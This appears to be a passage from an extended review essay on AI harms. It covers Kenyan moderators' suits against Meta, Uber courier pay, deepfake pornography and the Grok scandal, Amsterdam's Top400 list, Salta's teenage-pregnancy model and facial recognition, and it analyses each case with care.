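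Daniel Motaung, a moderator from South Africa, tried to organise a union and lost his job. In May 2022 he sued Meta and Sama, alleging that they had exploited him and his colleagues and damaged their mental health. Both companies have defended their employment practices.

Early in 2023 Sama closed its moderation business and declared about 260 moderators redundant. About 185 of them went to court that March. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*, they alleged that the redundancies were a punishment for organising, and that Meta had told Majorel, the contractor replacing Sama, not to hire them. In May more than 150 people who moderated for Meta, TikTok's owner ByteDance and OpenAI formed Africa's first content moderators' union.

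Meta argued that it was not registered in Kenya and had never employed the moderators, who worked for Sama. In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya rejected this in an interim ruling, calling Facebook their "true employer", according to Foxglove's *Huge ruling in Kenyan court threatens global model of outsourced content moderation* (2023). Foxglove is a British group supporting the moderators, but it had reason to be excited, because if other courts followed Ongaya, a technology company could no longer avoid responsibility for dangerous work by using a contractor. *Trauma Experienced by Staff at Nairobi Facebook Hub recognised in Legal Ruling* reported that the judge also ordered Meta to provide psychiatric care.

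Since then, the moderators have won most of the procedural arguments but little else. Settlement talks collapsed in October 2023. In September 2024 the Court of Appeal confirmed that Kenyan courts could hear both cases, and the employment court later refused to wait while Meta turned to the Supreme Court, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*. The court postponed further rulings in February 2026. In April it summoned officials linked to Meta to testify and let Motaung's amended claim go ahead, according to Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026), but it had not yet set a date for the full hearing.

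The group of 185 is asking for $1.6 billion, according to ABC News. That is over $8 million each, for a job that paid about $5,000 a year, so they would probably receive far less even if they won on every legal point. Another 30 former moderators have filed a new suit for 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million (Muthoni, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*). The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, when The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing (Ngugi, 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*).

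A separate Kenyan case concerns people whom moderation failed to protect. In autumn 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, Facebook posts identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the region's ruling party. Three weeks after the first post, men followed him home and shot him dead. In December 2022 his son, Abrham Meareg, sued Meta with Kenya's Katiba Institute and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser who had been targeted in similar posts. They allege that Facebook's algorithms amplified the hateful posts. They want Meta to demote such posts, hire enough moderators who know the relevant languages and set up a victims' fund, which allAfrica's *Kenya* puts at $2.4 billion.

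In April 2025 the High Court decided that it could hear the case. According to *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026), the court relied on the fact that Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the claim was filed. Sama stopped the work three months after the filing. The outsourced office, meant to keep Meta at a distance from its moderators, thus helped bring the company before a Kenyan court. A hearing on Meta's objections to new evidence was due on 12 November 2026.

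Only the Ethiopian dispute depends much on what an algorithm did. The moderators complain of traumatic material, poor care and an employer that denies employing them. Better AI could help them by removing the worst images before a person sees them, though it could also eliminate their jobs.

### UberCheats and the algorithmic boss

Couriers' complaints are more directly about software, which assigns their work, sets their pay and disciplines or dismisses them. This is called algorithmic management. Murgia told Vieira that many couriers valued the freedom to choose their hours but could not find out how the app calculated their pay.

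Armin Samii was cycling for UberEats in Pittsburgh in the summer of 2020 when the app sent him up one of the city's steepest hills. The trip was four miles, but Uber paid him for one, the distance in a straight line, according to WIRED's *Gig Workers Gather Their Own Data to Check the Algorithm's Math*. He told Salon's *Programmers say Uber Eats is systematically underpaying their workers* (2020) that he had received $16 for an hour and a half's work. After many emails and a recorded phone call, in which he says Uber admitted a bug, he got another $4:

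- Missing distance: 4 − 1 = 3 miles
- Implied rate: $4 ÷ 3 = about $1.33 a mile
- Hourly pay before the correction: $16 ÷ 1.5 = $10.67
- Hourly pay after it: $20 ÷ 1.5 = $13.33

Samii then spent 16 hours writing UberCheats, a free browser extension that checked mileage. Murgia (2024) explains in *The delivery rider who took on his faceless boss* that it calculated the real distance from the GPS coordinates in a courier's receipts. This was useful because Uber generally hid exact delivery addresses once a trip was over. Of the about 6,000 trips couriers logged, 17% appeared to be underpaid.

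Early on, Samii told Salon that the average shortfall was about 2.5 miles. If that held for all 1,020 affected trips, and Uber paid $1.33 per mile, couriers would have lost about $3.30 per affected trip, or 57 cents per trip overall. A courier making 50 deliveries a week would lose about $28. The average loss across all couriers was probably lower, since people who suspected underpayment had more reason to install the tool.

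Measuring a hilly route in a straight line is a programming mistake that can happen without AI. It mattered because Uber controlled the data needed to spot it, and a courier without Samii's training might never have noticed. Uber responded that it now showed couriers a price before they accepted a delivery. This lets them refuse a bad offer, but it also makes the price harder to check. Without a published formula, a courier who can prove that a trip was four miles rather than one still can't prove that it should have paid $9 instead of $7.

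Oldfield asks how an algorithm that fires people differs from a manager who does. For the person who loses the income, it may not differ. Managers can be unfair and vindictive, as Kinyua's story suggests, and software could in principle treat people more consistently.

Murgia's answer was scale, which is true but incomplete. Software also makes dismissal almost effortless. A manager has to take time over it and face the worker, and even a bad manager knows the reason and usually has a boss who can reverse the decision. An app can cut someone off in the middle of a shift, as happened to Lucas Myron, a courier in Lincoln, England, in The Guardian's *'It's a nightmare': couriers mystified by the algorithms that control their jobs*. He lost half his gig income one evening and struggled to find out why. Similarly, a platform deactivated Kinyua's account over a rule she had never heard of, and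 nobody replied to her appeal.

A human reviewer does not fix this if they have no power to act, which is the problem Murgia raises about proxies. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement in Uber's dismissal of several drivers was little more than symbolic.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 2 December 2026, comes fairly close to requiring this. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. Workers can demand a review and, if the decision infringed their rights, a correction or compensation. Platforms must also explain how their automated systems affect pay. These protections also cover the self-employed. If the facts show that a platform controls a worker, the law presumes the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise.

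The directive applies only to work done inside the EU, so it would not help Myron in Britain, Samii in Pittsburgh, or even a labeller in Nairobi whose client is European. Hiba might benefit, if her labelling company counts as a platform under Bulgarian law.

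## Deepfakes, police lists and welfare predictions: what caused the harm?

Murgia takes some comfort from the causes of the harms she describes. She told Vieira that people can fix human error, institutional bias and weak regulation without having to fix "a very complex technology that many of us don't understand". This is plausible for couriers' pay, since Uber could publish its formula at any time. It is harder to judge for deepfake pornography, crime prevention, teenage pregnancy and mass surveillance. One test is whether a better model, a better institution or no system at all would have prevented the harm.

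### Deepfake pornography

In November 2020 an acquaintance told Helen Mort, a poet from Sheffield, that he had come across her on a pornography website. Somebody had taken photographs from her old Facebook account and her private Instagram account and altered them to make her appear to be the victim of a gang rape. Cluley writes in *How it feels to be a victim of deepfake pornography* that Mort does not know who did it and that the police could do nothing. In Linnecar's *Author Helen Mort discusses her experience of deepfake image abuse* (2026), Mort recalls panicking and finding "just nothing out there about it".

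The women Murgia interviewed dreamt about the images, took anti-anxiety medication and left social media. They changed their hair for fear of being recognised, and got tattoos to have an identity that nobody else knew about. Powerful women have little protection either. *We must fight the deepfake future* (Huxford, 2025) reports that Penny Mordaunt, a former British cabinet minister, said in 2025 that forgers had put her face into violent pornography while she was in parliament.

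Murgia suggested to Vieira that AI-made images should carry a watermark or other marker identifying them as fake. This would help with political disinformation, where the damage comes from people believing the image. It would do much less for Mort, because colleagues would still have seen the image, and Murgia says that women who know an image is false still feel that it "fractures your identity".

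Murgia also told Vieira that about 98% of deepfakes online are pornographic and that about 99% of those show women. Both figures match a 2023 report by Security Hero, a company that reviews identity-protection services. It counted 95,820 deepfake videos on more than 100 websites and 85 channels on video platforms. In 2019, the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos, 96% of them pornographic.

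The 98% is therefore a share of the videos that one company found, partly on sites that specialise in deepfakes. It leaves out still images, audio and anything people send privately. Huxford repeats the figure beside an estimate that people shared half a million deepfakes in 2023, about five times as many as Security Hero counted. Security Hero's figures imply roughly 93,900 pornographic videos. If the larger estimate included no other pornographic deepfakes, the share would be only 19%. That is surely too low, but it shows how much the share depends on which deepfakes are counted.

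The same report seems to conflict with another of Murgia's claims, that most victims are ordinary women, because it found that 94% of the people in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment. But she is probably right about images that never reach a public site. In 2020 Sensity, formerly Deeptrace, studied a Telegram bot that "undressed" women in photographs and found that about 70% of the targets were private individuals. Sexual deepfakes overwhelmingly target women and are very common, but the 98% figure is not a reliable measure of all deepfakes.

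Oldfield complains that the book leaves out remedies. There were few when Murgia was writing, but there are more now:

- **England and Wales:** sharing a sexual deepfake without consent became an offence in January 2024. Parliament passed a further offence, of creating one or asking someone else to create it, in June 2025. The government did not bring it into force until February 2026, so Huxford could still write in July 2025 that making one was legal.
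- **United States:** the Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish such images knowingly. Since May 2026 platforms have also had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies.

The American removal duty would probably have helped Mort most. A criminal law is of limited help when nobody knows who broke it, but a website can take down a picture without identifying its maker. Removal won't reach every copy on people's own devices, the problem Murgia compares to whack-a-mole.

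The Grok scandal gave the British government a reason to hurry. Around New Year 2026, users of Elon Musk's social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress women and children in photographs on request and post the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In January the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission each opened an investigation into X, and X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

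A more capable model would not have prevented any of this, because it would only have made the fakes more convincing. Forgers could already do such work with photo-editing software, but AI removed the need for skill and patience, which had kept the number of forgers down. Better institutions can restore some of that difficulty. X's owners could have chosen not to give millions of people this tool. But anyone can run freely available image models on their own computer, and no company can now recall those. Murgia sees the failure as human, and she is right about who is to blame, but the technology still accounts for much of the scale of the harm.

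### Amsterdam's Top400

In 2011, after a run of violent robberies, Amsterdam began the Top600, a list of people who had repeatedly committed what the city calls high-impact crimes, such as robbery, burglary and serious assault. In late 2015 it added the Top400, for people aged 12 to 23 who it feared would end up doing the same. Each person listed gets a "director", who coordinates police, schools, youth care and other organisations. The programme offers help with school, debts or work, and punishes new offences quickly.

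Murgia told Vieira that the second list consisted largely of siblings of people on the first, some of whom had never committed a crime. This seems to be wrong. In answers to parliament, published as *Vragen van de leden Leijten, Kwint en Van Nispen* (Tweede Kamer, 2022), the Dutch justice minister said that siblings went on the list only if they met its criteria themselves. But PILP's *Top400* (2022), a report by human-rights campaigners based on more than 4,000 pages of city documents, explains that officials routinely screened the younger brothers and sisters of anyone listed. The public health service dealt with those up to the age of eight, and a special intervention team dealt with the rest. So a child with no offences could be scrutinised because of a brother without being on the Top400.

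#### Fixed criteria and a model's score

For most people, no model was involved. In *Recente media-aandacht voor de Top400-aanpak*, the mayor, Femke Halsema (2022), told the city council that to be listed, a young person needed at least two arrests, one for a high-impact crime, and three "care signals". These included truancy, a court order, an arrest between the ages of 12 and 14 and involvement in domestic violence. Halsema denied that the city listed victims of domestic violence. The city listed no one solely for being a victim, but PILP's copy of the 2021 criteria shows that being a victim or a witness counted as one of the three signals.

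PILP found that the city had designed the criteria partly by asking its districts to name their ten worst troublemakers, then looking for what those young people had in common. Officials see more of the teenagers who hang around on heavily policed streets, so their idea of a troublemaker was bound to reflect that. The criteria look objective because anyone can count arrests, but the bias came from human judgement, as in Obermeyer's knee research, although no machine learning was involved here.

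The exception was in July 2016, when the city used a police tool called ProKid+ to add 125 young people. ProKid+ estimated the chance that someone aged 12 to 18 would commit at least one robbery. It used police records of incidents in which the person was a suspect, incidents at their home address, and the people they had allegedly offended with, so a child's score could rise because of what someone else in the household had done.

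The minister told parliament that ProKid+ was not AI because it was not self-learning, which is a narrow definition. According to *Identifying potential offenders on the basis of police records* (2017), the developers based ProKid's algorithms on logistic regression, using police data on 31,769 adolescents. Logistic regression gives each factor a weight, adds up the weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. The weights come from patterns in past cases, so ProKid+ fits Murgia's definition of AI even though it did not keep learning once in use.

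Researchers at Nijmegen judged the evidence for its predictive validity convincing, but a tool can predict much better than chance and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 adolescents will commit a robbery, and that a tool flags 70% of them and 5% of everyone else:

- Correctly flagged: 100 × 0.70 = 70
- Wrongly flagged: 9,900 × 0.05 = 495
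- Share of flags that are correct: 70 ÷ 565 = about 12%

As safeguards, the city required everyone ProKid+ selected to have at least one arrest as a suspect, and staff checked each file by hand. But the directors struggled to explain to parents why their children were on the list. PILP quotes an internal briefing that told staff not to mention the system's name, the "likelihood of committing offence" or its "predictive value". Halsema says the city did explain the reasons, in letters and at meetings for parents. Both accounts could be true, but the explanation would be inadequate if it left out the score.

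The city stopped using ProKid+ because people could not follow how it weighed the factors, but it kept the 125 people on the list for their full two years. This probably explains why Bits of Freedom's *Fighting for algorithmic justice* (2026) describes the algorithm as in use for two years, while the city calls it a one-off trial.

PILP also argues that politicians wanted 400 names and pushed officials to loosen the criteria until they had them. In 2017 the list had only about 200 people, and council members asked whether the city could stretch the rules. Halsema replies that the list would have been full if the city had simply relaxed the criteria. That is a good point against the strongest version of the charge, but the 125 people from the ProKid+ trial probably made up more than half of the list in 2017.

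#### What being listed meant

Damien Sardjoe, whose story Murgia tells, went on a police list at 14. Police had arrested him for two street robberies, one of them violent. He told the Taipei Times (2021) that officers then raided his home whenever there was a crime in the area and kept stopping him in the street to ask for ID. "I felt very spied on," he said. By 20 he was a youth worker. The newspaper reports that he was on the Top600 list and his older brother on the Top400, but The Wire's review of the book puts Damien on the Top400.

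Whichever list it was, he was not an innocent child whom a computer had mistaken for a criminal. He complains about what the police did to him next. City documents contain similar accounts. One director noted that police constantly asked a boy on the Top400 for his ID. The city could also ask street coaches, who dealt with nuisance, to report whether someone was skipping school or had an expensive new scooter.

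PILP fears a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the police watch people on the list more closely, and those who become suspects again can stay on it longer. This could happen, but it doesn't seem to have been usual. The minimum stay was two years, and Halsema gives the average as two years and one month. If an extension lasted a year, only about one person in 12 had one, though some of those who left may have moved up to the Top600.

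The lack of any real appeal is harder to defend. The minister explained that a listing was not a formal decision, so nobody could object to it or appeal. People could ask the city to erase their data, and the mayor, who chairs the programme's steering group, decided those requests. By December 2022 a few people had objected to a refusal, and none had succeeded. This is a very clear example of the loss of proxy agency that Murgia describes, and most of it involved a list that officials made by counting.

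#### Whether it worked, and what replaced it

PILP knew of no independent evaluation of the Top400. WODC, the justice ministry's research centre, has independently evaluated the Top600 and found no indications that the approach leads to less reoffending (*Geen aanwijzingen dat Top600-aanpak leidt tot minder recidive*). A comparable group who were not on the list reoffended slightly less, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025). The researchers thought the group's problems might be too severe for the approach to help, and said the city did not seem to have carried it out as planned.

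The city had declared the Top600 a success in 2014, partly because reoffending had fallen. But people tend to enter such a list when their offending is at its worst, so many would have offended less afterwards anyway. Serious crime was also falling across the Netherlands. Only a comparison group can separate these effects from the effect of the programme. The result does not show that the Top400 failed too, since its members were younger and less involved in crime, but the city had expanded the idea before anyone had tested it.

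The Top400 is now called Safe Alternative. *Person-centred approach*, an entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, listed it as in use in September 2025, with no risk score. The police test in the register seems looser than the one Halsema described, since it requires only one arrest for a high-impact crime in five years or two arrests for other offences in two years. Three care signals are still necessary. Gemeente Amstelveen's *Ontwikkeling Top600* (2025), a letter from a neighbouring council, said a single new method would replace both programmes from 2026. Amsterdam also planned to check more often whether keeping someone on the programme was proportionate, and to drop the aim of keeping siblings out of crime, which it accepted could stigmatise them.

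Campaigners won some changes themselves. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, threatened to sue, and the city agreed to end covert observation by street coaches and limit what schools had to share. Halsema refused a settlement, insisting that the city had done nothing unlawful. The group then dropped the case, partly because the city's concessions had weakened it.

A better model would have made little difference in Amsterdam, because the city stopped using ProKid+ after one round, and the police stops, the secrecy and the lack of an appeal did not depend on it. Changes to how the city ran the list would have helped a great deal, such as keeping the police out of the support it offered and telling parents exactly why their sons were listed. Offering the same support without a list might have been better still. This is Murgia's best case for blaming people rather than technology,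 so it is a rather poor example of the harm AI does.

### Predicting pregnancy in Salta

In Salta, a poor province in northern Argentina, the technology itself was faulty. The provincial government worked with Microsoft on a model to identify girls likely to become pregnant as teenagers, so that social workers could intervene. Local officials went from house to house in poor neighbourhoods, collecting data on age, ethnicity, disability, country of origin and whether the bathroom had hot water. In 2018 the governor, Juan Manuel Urtubey, said on television that the system could identify by name, five or six years ahead, a girl who was "86% predestined" to have a teenage pregnancy.

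That is a misuse of the number. An accuracy of 86% means that the model classified 86 of every 100 test cases correctly, not that a girl it flags has an 86% chance of becoming pregnant, let alone that she is predestined to. A useless model can also have high accuracy. If 15 girls in 100 became pregnant, a program that predicted "no" for every girl would be 85% accurate without identifying anyone to help.

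The University of Buenos Aires's applied AI laboratory examined the published method and found a more basic error. Developers are supposed to test a model on cases it has not seen, but the Salta test data included near-copies of cases from the training data. This can happen when developers balance a dataset by duplicating or imitating rare cases before splitting it into training and test sets. The test then overstates the model's accuracy, because the model has already seen nearly identical cases.

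Suppose that 60 of 100 test cases are near-copies, all of which the model gets right, and that it also gets 26 of the 40 new cases right. These figures are only an illustration:

- Reported accuracy: (60 + 26) ÷ 100 = 86%
- Accuracy on new people: 26 ÷ 40 = 65%

The laboratory also objected that the records were probably biased, because families may not tell an official at the door about a daughter's pregnancy or abortion. It further objected that the data showed whether girls had already been pregnant when surveyed, so it could not support a forecast five or six years ahead. Correcting the test would have exposed the inflated score, but checking whether the forecast worked would have required following girls for years.

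Even perfect predictions would not have prevented most of the harm. The Earthbound Report says that officials promoted the scheme to conservative politicians as a way to reduce abortions, and that the scheme ostracised the girls it identified while ignoring the boys and men involved. A correct prediction carries the same stigma as a wrong one, and a social worker cannot tell from it whether a girl needs contraception, a reason to stay at school or protection from an abuser.

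The best alternative here was probably to have no prediction system. A national programme that began in 2017 and covered parts of Salta put advisers in schools and offered teenagers free long-acting contraception without ranking them. Argentina's teenage birth rate fell by about half between 2017 and 2021. The programme doesn't explain the whole fall, since the rate also fell elsewhere, but it shows that a government could help girls in poor districts without predicting which of them would become pregnant. Ranking makes more sense when help is so scarce that somebody has to choose who gets it, but then the province needed to show that the model's selections were better than a local nurse's.

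### Facial recognition and Xinjiang

Facial recognition harms people both when it fails and when it works. In 2020 police in Detroit arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software wrongly matched his driving-licence photograph to an image from a shop's camera. A more accurate model might have prevented the arrest, and a detective could have prevented it by checking where Williams was on the day of the theft. In a 2024 settlement Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a match, which is the kind of institutional reform Murgia has in mind.

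Murgia also describes the surveillance of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government has detained very large numbers of them. The Wire's review says that the authorities there watch Uyghurs for even slight changes in facial expression. Emotion-recognition software is unreliable, and a police officer who trusts it may treat fear as guilt. But most of the surveillance doesn't depend on reading emotions. Human Rights Watch analysed a police app from the region in 2019 and found that the system combined cameras, checkpoints and personal records. It flagged people for behaviour as ordinary as using too much electricity or avoiding their own front door, and officers then decided whom to question or detain.

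Fewer errors would only make this system better at finding the people the government wants to control. From the government's point of view, there is also no institutional failure to correct, because the police are doing what it asks. Murgia's hopeful view assumes that the operator wants a good outcome but has made mistakes, as was arguably true of Amsterdam and Salta. When the operator intends the harm, outsiders can only try to stop it from getting the tools. The United States tried this in October 2019 by restricting exports to the camera maker Hikvision, the facial-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, and other Chinese firms over their part in the repression. By then, those companies had already built much of what the police were using.
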